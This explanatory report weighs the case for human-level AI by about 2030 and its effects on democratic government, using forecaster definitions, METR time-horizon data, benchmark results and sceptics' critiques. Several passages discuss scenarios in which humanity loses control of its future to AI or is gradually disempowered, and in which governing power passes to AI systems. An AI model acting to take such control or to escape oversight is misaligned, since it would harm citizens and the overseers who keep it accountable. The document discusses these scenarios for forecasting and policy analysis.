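# Human-Level AI by About 2030 and the Future of Democratic Government: The Case, the Critiques and the Evidence on Timelines

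## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Human-level AI, or parity, is artificial intelligence that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. Some forecasters and the heads of several AI companies expect it by about 2030. Some also expect AI to keep improving until it becomes superintelligence, which far exceeds the best people in virtually every intellectual field. Some also argue that democratic government would work very differently as a result, and that people might do much less of the governing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how the next few years might go, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over a decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

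The claim has three links:

1. Parity: AI matches people at nearly all intellectual work by about 2030.
2. Rapid growth: AI then goes on improving quickly, because AI systems develop more capable successors, which do the same in turn (recursive self-improvement).
3. Political change: democratic institutions, and the part people play in them, change as a result.

Each link can fail on its own. For example, AI could reach parity with humans on time but growth could then disappoint, and many AI researchers seem to expect something like that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Some questions asked what would follow once machines could outdo people at every task. The median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions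 two years later, and a 60% chance after thirty years.

Growth could also begin before parity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that companies may well automate AI research before most other work because it is mainly digital, has clear measures of success, and brings a competitive edge, and because AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. The acceleration would then help to produce parity, so the two links are not independent. A projection that AI will fall short by 2030 at today's pace therefore does not by itself refute this version of the claim.

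Political change might not follow even if AI did everything the forecasters expect, because a legislature can forbid a use of AI and an agency can decline to buy it. Political change could also follow later than 2030, and the delay would mostly give more time to prepare. More than half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought AI's potential to strengthen authoritarian control warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern, although their combined forecast put machines that outperform people at every task nearer to mid-century than to 2030.

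### Where the idea comes from

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument for rapid growth in machine intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Forecasters still use his argument, although the date has passed by which he thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine, the end of the twentieth century.

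Today's forecasters often start with large numbers of AIs that are skilled at AI research, a less demanding starting point than Good's machine that is better than anyone at everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within the coming years, and imagines a starting population of about a hundred thousand AI researchers at human expert level.

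The political arguments in their present form date from 2021 on. Ben Garfinkel asked that year whether democracy would outlast the state's need for its people's labour. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, worried about something else: that societies would hand the work of governing to AI because it did the work well. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for human-level AI.)

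### How high is the bar for parity?

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) classified definitions of AGI and found no agreement even on what kind of achievement should count. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work". Another test is whether a machine can go into an average American home and make coffee. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, which tracks gradual progress instead of setting a single threshold. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard each of these choices as a judgement about which work matters. Their point has some force for questions about government, because jury duty, canvassing and voting have little or no market price.

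Forecasters need more precise definitions so that someone can later judge whether a forecast came true. The table below sets out six thresholds from four groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction). Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two questions. The easier one, now known as the "weakly general AI" question, was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the prediction market Manifold reproduces its criteria in full. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence". The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses two milestones defined in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead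 and colleagues, 2026).

| Threshold | People to match or beat | Work it covers | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On the market; costs at most five times as much as human labour; most of the panel agrees that it exists |
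| Metaculus: weakly general AI | A typical college-educated person | A Turing test, common-sense sentence puzzles, SAT mathematics, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | One unified system |
| Manifold, mirroring Metaculus: general AI | At least some people | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, assembly of a model car, exam questions in many fields, programming problems | One unified system |
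| Grace and colleagues: high-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Every task, physical ones included | Unaided, and cheaper than people; leaves out aspects where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service |
| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher | The best human researchers, working without AI | AI research | A company would rather rely on the AI researchers alone |
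| Lifland and colleagues: Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top human experts | Virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work | None in the short definition |

A tax official's job can be tested against these. She might check returns, answer letters, choose which businesses to audit, interview their owners, occasionally count the stock in a warehouse, and sign assessments that people must pay.

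An AI system could satisfy the easier Metaculus question, or qualify as a Superhuman AI Researcher, without being able to do any of this. The Superhuman AI Researcher is defined by a different job, though its makers would presumably turn it to other work soon afterwards. The harder Metaculus question comes a little closer because it includes exam questions, but it has nothing like an audit that runs for months. It also includes a robotics task with a model car, which is irrelevant to tax office work and could leave the question unresolved after AI had taken over most desk jobs.

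Of the thresholds that do cover her work, AI would probably meet the Forecasting Research Institute's first in her job. That threshold excludes her work in the warehouse and allows for failure at a tenth of her desk tasks, which might include the hardest interviews or the decision to refer someone for prosecution. AI could meet it in her job years before the panel agreed that AGI existed, because AI must also meet it in every other mainly non-physical occupation. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would beat the best tax inspector in the country at nearly all of the desk work, including the hardest tasks. High-level machine intelligence would also count the stock, and for less money.

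It is harder to say whether the thresholds cover her signature. AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore the aspects of a task where being human is an intrinsic advantage, and one could argue that signing is one of them, because its legal purpose is to have a person who can answer for the decision. If so, even the most demanding threshold in the table leaves out the part of her job that matters most for democracy. AI Impacts also told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". A machine might be able to do her job some time before a tax office buys one, because diffusion (the spread of a technology into firms and agencies) has its own pace.

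Small changes in wording can move these thresholds a long way. A note in the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes the same event as AI outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which raises the level of human performance AI must beat but loosens the requirement on how many tasks it must cover. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. These should be nearly the same event, but in the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the dates given a 50% chance were still 56 years apart, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Grace and colleagues found an even wider gap in 2023 and could not explain it. They noted that the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such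 as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think harder about the difficult cases.

Under a looser definition, human-level AI may already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% said it already exists. The sample is small, but that answer would make little sense under AI Impacts' definition.

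So the headline dates are not directly comparable. Lifland and colleagues expect their Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts AGI at 2050. Part of that difference is real disagreement, and part arises because the first forecast covers one profession and the second covers all of them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that people who discuss "timelines" may mean when the system itself arrives, when it affects the physical world, or when human decisions no longer alter the outcome.

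The political literature uses an even lower bar. Lazar and Pascal define AGI as a system that performs any cognitive function at the level of the median human or better. The median human knows very little tax law, so a system that only just met this definition could not answer the official's letters. Their argument depends on AI that governs better than the people who govern now, and a forecast date for median-level AI is little evidence of when that would come.

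### What counts as democratic government?

Democracy has several definitions too. Carnegie Endowment researchers, in a January 2026 paper on AI and democracy, listed participatory, deliberative and representative ones, along with others that take in justice, the rule of law and wider social and economic conditions. Lazar and Pascal put it in terms of principle: the people are sovereign, and they stand as equals and govern together, at least through representatives. That is hard to check from one year to the next. Four narrower parts are easier:

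- Contested elections: rival parties can campaign and win, and the losers leave office.
- Equal votes: every adult citizen has one, and each counts the same.
- Civil liberties: people can speak, publish, organise and protest without punishment.
- Officials bound by law and removable: courts can overturn what officials do, and voters or their representatives can get rid of them.

AI could weaken one part while the others hold. If an AI system set tax assessments and no court could find out how, that would weaken the last part, even while elections went on as before. If a government used AI to read every citizen's messages, civil liberties would suffer first. The definition is deliberately narrow. People who think democracy also requires rough equality of income would count mass unemployment as damage to democracy in itself, but under this definition unemployment counts only if it weakens one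 of the four parts.

Democracy is already in decline, so a further decline by 2030 would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Carnegie Endowment researchers noted that, by the ratings of the V-Dem project, the average person's level of democracy in 2024 was back where it had been in 1985. They also counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies.

### What could "reshape" mean?

In the mildest sense, AI changes how institutions work but leaves the same people in charge. Carnegie Endowment researchers identify four areas where AI bears on democracy: elections, citizen deliberation, government services and social cohesion. They find both threats and opportunities in each. Changes of this mild kind, such as a tax office answering letters within a minute or a party drafting its leaflets with a chatbot, don't require human-level AI.

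Power could also move to fewer people. A minister whose AI systems assess and collect every tax no longer depends on thousands of officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Elections could continue while this happens, at least for a while. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts assessed 24 categories of AI risk and placed power centralisation among the five most likely to cause the most severe harms. These experts specialise in AI risk, so high ratings are to be expected, but they treated power centralisation as separate from misinformation and from weapons.

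In the strongest sense, people stop making the decisions. Lazar and Pascal describe how that could happen without a machine seizing control. AI that outdoes most people at all cognitive tasks would very likely outdo them at designing, carrying out and enforcing rules, so schools, workplaces and agencies would have a reason to give it governing power. Once it performed its tasks well, people would be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and then to let it set the priorities. A handover happens when people give AI authority rather than just a task. A legislature that asks an AI system for ten tax schedules and picks one has given it a task. If the members adopt whatever schedule the system recommends, year after year, they have handed over the decision even though they still vote on it.

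The doubtful step in the argument is from AI performing well to people deferring to it. Lazar and Pascal support it with decades of research on automation, in fields from manufacturing to algorithmic trading, where people supervising a machine fail to step in when it matters. But most politicians want to stay in charge, a motive that a bored supervisor lacks. They might keep their authority for that reason alone, or hand it over in dull areas and keep it in those that win votes.

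Writers on AI often don't say which sense they mean. In November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean gradual disempowerment. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them. Even this meaning covers two of the senses above, because the influence that most people lose may go to a few other people or to no person.

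## What evidence points to human-level AI by about 2030?

The most widely cited evidence for human-level AI by about 2030 is the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the horizon keeps growing at roughly its past rates, it will reach a full working year between late 2027 and 2031. Benchmark scores and the mathematics results of autumn 2026 also show fast progress. But nearly all of this evidence comes from work that a computer can mark, and much of a tax official's work, for example, cannot be marked that way.

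### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on software tasks. In its original study, it paid them extra for speed or success and counted them as failing if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. METR took the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of the task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one slow worker distorts the geometric mean less.) METR then gave the same tasks to AI models, with no time limit and a generous limit on the text they could process. Counting only the people who succeeded within eight hours probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

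For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is exactly 50%. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model would complete about 65% of six-hour tasks and 35% of 24-hour tasks, and it would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 2.4 hours or shorter. A model's 80% horizon can therefore be several times shorter than its 50% horizon.

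The 50% horizon has grown more than 250-fold since GPT-4:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

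The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may be somewhat high. The values also depend on the choice of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 minutes on the original set and 60 on the revised one. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound and can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down in spring 2026.

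By METR's January figures, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates fall between the two. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

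Part of the fast growth in time horizons may come from how the scale works. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's successors crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so their gains are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. But the pace did not drop afterwards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about twelvefold in a year, doubling every three and a half months or less, all in the range where Fithian found that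 longer tasks are harder.

METR published a new measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people. This is probably unavoidable for such long tasks, but it makes the top of the scale less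 certain than the part METR timed directly.

### How long until AI can do a year of work?

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 167 times Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or about 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, a model would complete year-long tasks half the time by mid-2028. If each takes 196 days, that would happen in early 2030.

The same calculation works for the 80% horizon, which is closer to what an employer would want. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that this horizon had reached three hours by April 2026. That leaves about 9.4 doublings to go.

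| Doubling time | Year-long tasks at 50% success | Year-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Four months (readings from spring 2026) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | Early 2030 | Spring 2031 |

Five of the six dates fall before the end of 2030, which is the core of the case for parity by then. The growth rate affects the date more than the required success rate does. Requiring 80% reliability delays the date by less than a year at the fastest growth rate and by a little over a year at the slowest.

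All six dates depend on the growth continuing at a constant rate for years beyond the range that METR can measure well. They also depend on nobody slowing development on purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

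It is less clear that a one-year horizon would amount to parity. In length, it is a stricter test than most jobs need. The tax official's longest task might be an audit of 300 hours over several months, and at four months per doubling the 50% horizon would reach 300 hours in the second half of 2027. But the test is too lenient about reliability, because a tax office could not use a system that botched half its audits unless someone could easily spot the bad ones. It is also too lenient because METR's original tasks are software tasks, with no hostile business owner to interview and no colleague to persuade. Even in software-heavy work inside AI companies, success rates are lower than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% success rate in October on research tasks of two to four hours.

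### Benchmarks that stopped being hard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can compare models that never took the same test, and it still works when the easier tests are no longer useful. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, and a September 2026 update puts the rate at 14. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have risen even faster since October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence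 that METR found most informative.

The index supports the view that progress is broad and steady, because it doesn't rely on one set of software tasks. But it can't be used to predict when AI will reach human level, because no score on it corresponds to that level. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by about 60 points between September 2026 and the end of 2030, about one and a half times the gap between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Someone who has used both models can form only an impression of how large that change would be.

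Some benchmarks have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved very quickly. One is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The two scores are not quite comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. But no plausible correction could account for a rise of that size.

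The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test, released in March 2026, puts a player into unfamiliar environments without explaining the rules. People can solve all of the environments, while the best AI model at launch scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with other models, and by that measure the test isn't saturated yet. Greg Kamradt of the foundation called the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance" on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI chose a favourable quotation, but the foundation's own scores support it.

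Saturation tends to look more sudden than the progress behind it. Todd notes that a jump from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Scores on a benchmark may therefore stay near zero for a long time while models improve, then approach the maximum within months. This makes parity harder to establish in practice, because a saturated benchmark provides no further evidence and the tests that replace it are slower to build and harder to mark.

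### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Models also began to solve problems whose answers nobody knew. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes OpenAI's result more narrowly, as a solution to a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote the result out in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In October OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and said that those without one could contain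 errors.

The most famous claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function equals zero only at a known set of "trivial" points and at points with real part 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

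Lean checks a proof with a small program called a kernel, which tests whether each step follows from the basic axioms and earlier results. This guards against gaps in the argument, but a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass. The volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, therefore checked four things, which Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out:

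1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts in number theory had examined.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition and found that they matched.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages.

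Using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities said that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks with Anthropic's coding tool. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland clarifies that the code proves it only for Dirichlet L-functions, not for the wider families of functions to which mathematicians sometimes apply the name.

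An error in the logic now seems very unlikely, but mathematicians lack an understanding of why the proof works. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines for readability and one of about 76,000. Claude wrote all the code under human direction, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The team cautioned that no mathematician had yet read the proof in full. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the compact version by machine and is writing an explanation with the help of several AI models. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge added to the confusion by saying that a written proof would exceed 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke.

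The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This is partly because its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. No proof announced in 2026 could therefore win the prize before late 2028.

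Alpöge says he chose the direction of the work, starting from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof relies on a piece of calculus that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge takes credit for the idea of replacing it with a series of transformations. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and with calculating how many transformations the proof needed. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. If this is accurate, the best mathematical AI still benefited from an expert's sense of where to look, but then went beyond his expertise.

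This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score in that no answer existed for the model to have seen in training. But it is weaker in that a company chooses which results to announce, whereas a benchmark counts failures as well as successes. Nobody outside the company knows how many famous problems Claude tried and failed to solve. The proof also can't be usefully placed on METR's scale. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for 167 years, but one success after an unknown number of attempts doesn't establish a 50% success rate on any kind of task.

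Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a model can try thousands of approaches and learn from a program that immediately checks whether each proof is valid. Results in physics are harder to check. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra, and scientists still debate it. Inc. Russia also points out that AI can't shorten the experiments on which physics, chemistry and biology depend. No one can write a program that checks tax audits this way either, because reasonable inspectors disagree about whether a business owner was careless or lying. The mathematics results make it much more likely that AI will surpass people by 2030 in fields where a machine can check the work. They should change estimates for other intellectual work much less, and METR's failed attempt to get useful test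 designs from current models is a reason for caution about that work.

### Can the growth in computing power last?

The case for 2030 depends on both the trends and the causes of progress continuing. Todd names four causes: training on more data with more computing power (pretraining), training by trial and error on tasks with a reward (reinforcement learning), letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and better software for using models as agents. He judges that all four were still working in October 2026. The first three use computing power directly.

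Spending on AI has grown fast. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to an estimate that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Much of that goes on data centres and chips for AI. Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, double the figure a year earlier. Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, which is income to set against the spending.

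But the growth can't continue at this rate for long. Four more years at 77% would take the four companies' spending above $7 trillion in 2030, more than Germany's annual output. Power and chips could run short before money does, because power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build. The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts by Epoch's estimate. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so a data centre ten times the size would need about ten reactors.

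Reinforcement learning may hit a limit sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this kind of training raised the horizon's growth from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year recently, and that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could multiply that amount many times over without buying many more chips. Once the share reaches half, the company can at most double the amount without buying more. The argument seems sound, though better methods could offset some of the slowdown, and Todd saw no slowdown by October.

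A slowdown of this kind would not by itself delay year-long tasks beyond 2030. If the 50% horizon had gone back to tripling each year from February 2026, it would still reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, in late 2030. If a shortage of chips or power lengthened the doubling time to a year, the horizon would not reach 2,000 hours until 2033.

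## Why do sceptics think these trends mislead?

Sceptics raise four main objections to the case for parity by 2030: benchmarks are tidier than real work, a model that succeeds half the time can't replace anyone, today's methods lack abilities that every office worker has, and institutions adopt new technology slowly. The best new evidence, which comes from inside the AI companies, suggests that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) are getting better at long tasks almost as fast as METR's trend implies, but have hardly become more dependable at short ones. If both patterns continued, agents could succeed half the time at a year of research work by about the end of 2030, but not reliably until the 2040s.

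### Benchmarks are tidier than work

In November 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because they favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. He looked instead at how often agents at OpenAI and Google finish the tasks researchers there give them. By his estimate, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

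The companies' own publications are consistent with this view. OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, well below 80%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved. But the 16 minutes is Naam's adjusted figure. He raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

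Some of the gap comes from the benchmark figure. Naam extrapolated the nine hours from Epoch's capabilities index, on which each five-point rise has accompanied roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The longest horizon METR had measured by April was three hours, which is only 11 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although OpenAI's agents had benefited from another six months of progress. METR also timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. If this difference in skill explains a factor of ten, messiness explains only a factor of three or four. An employer would still care about the whole gap, because OpenAI would otherwise give the work to a specialist.

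A 33-fold gap also matters less if horizons grow exponentially, because it is only about five doublings (2⁵ = 32). If real-world horizons double every four months, they trail the benchmarks by about 20 months, and the projected date for year-long tasks at 80% success moves from mid-2029 to early 2031.

Naam denies that real-world horizons grow that fast. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. As a rough check, the table below applies METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's published success rates, treating all two-to-four-hour tasks as taking 2.8 hours and all four-to-eight-hour tasks as taking 5.7.

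| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubles every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, and would reach a working year in late 2030. The 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months and would not reach a working year until the late 2040s. Naam and the forecasters he criticises could therefore each be right about a different success rate.

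The 80% estimates are fragile because they concern tasks much shorter than any in the table. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same method would put the 80% horizon at 28 minutes and its doubling time at about six months. But Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) provides direct evidence on short tasks. It found that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks under 15 minutes between January and July. Their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, and results in July were close to the average for the whole period.

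OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The figures would overstate progress if researchers have learned what agents are good at and give them easier work, and understate it if researchers have come to trust agents and give them harder work.

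Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents handled 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the rate at only 29% for building environments to train and test models. That fits METR's experience of getting no useful test designs from AI. Several of the weak areas are software work, so success varies within software as well as between software and other work.

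Employers could also narrow the gap by making the work tidier. Coey points out in *On Jaggedness* that today's jobs were designed before AI existed, and that firms may have strong reasons to make them less messy and easier to divide into parts. For example, a tax office could require every business to file its accounts in one format and replace some interviews with written questions. This would help less with tax evaders, who have reasons to keep their affairs messy.

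Agents can also be very useful before they are reliable. Infobae describes an internal OpenAI survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The sample is small and the respondents build these models, but the result would be surprising if agents were no better than their 80% horizon suggests.

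### Half the time is not good enough

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called METR's standard of a 50% success rate arbitrary. He accepted that Claude Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted METR's tasks by that standard, but saw plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He argued that reliability has been the main problem with these systems and that a graph of 50% horizons doesn't measure it.

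METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. On the previous section's example curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 95% success on tasks of about 24 minutes and 99% on tasks of under four minutes. The 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by nearly eight doublings, or about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months.

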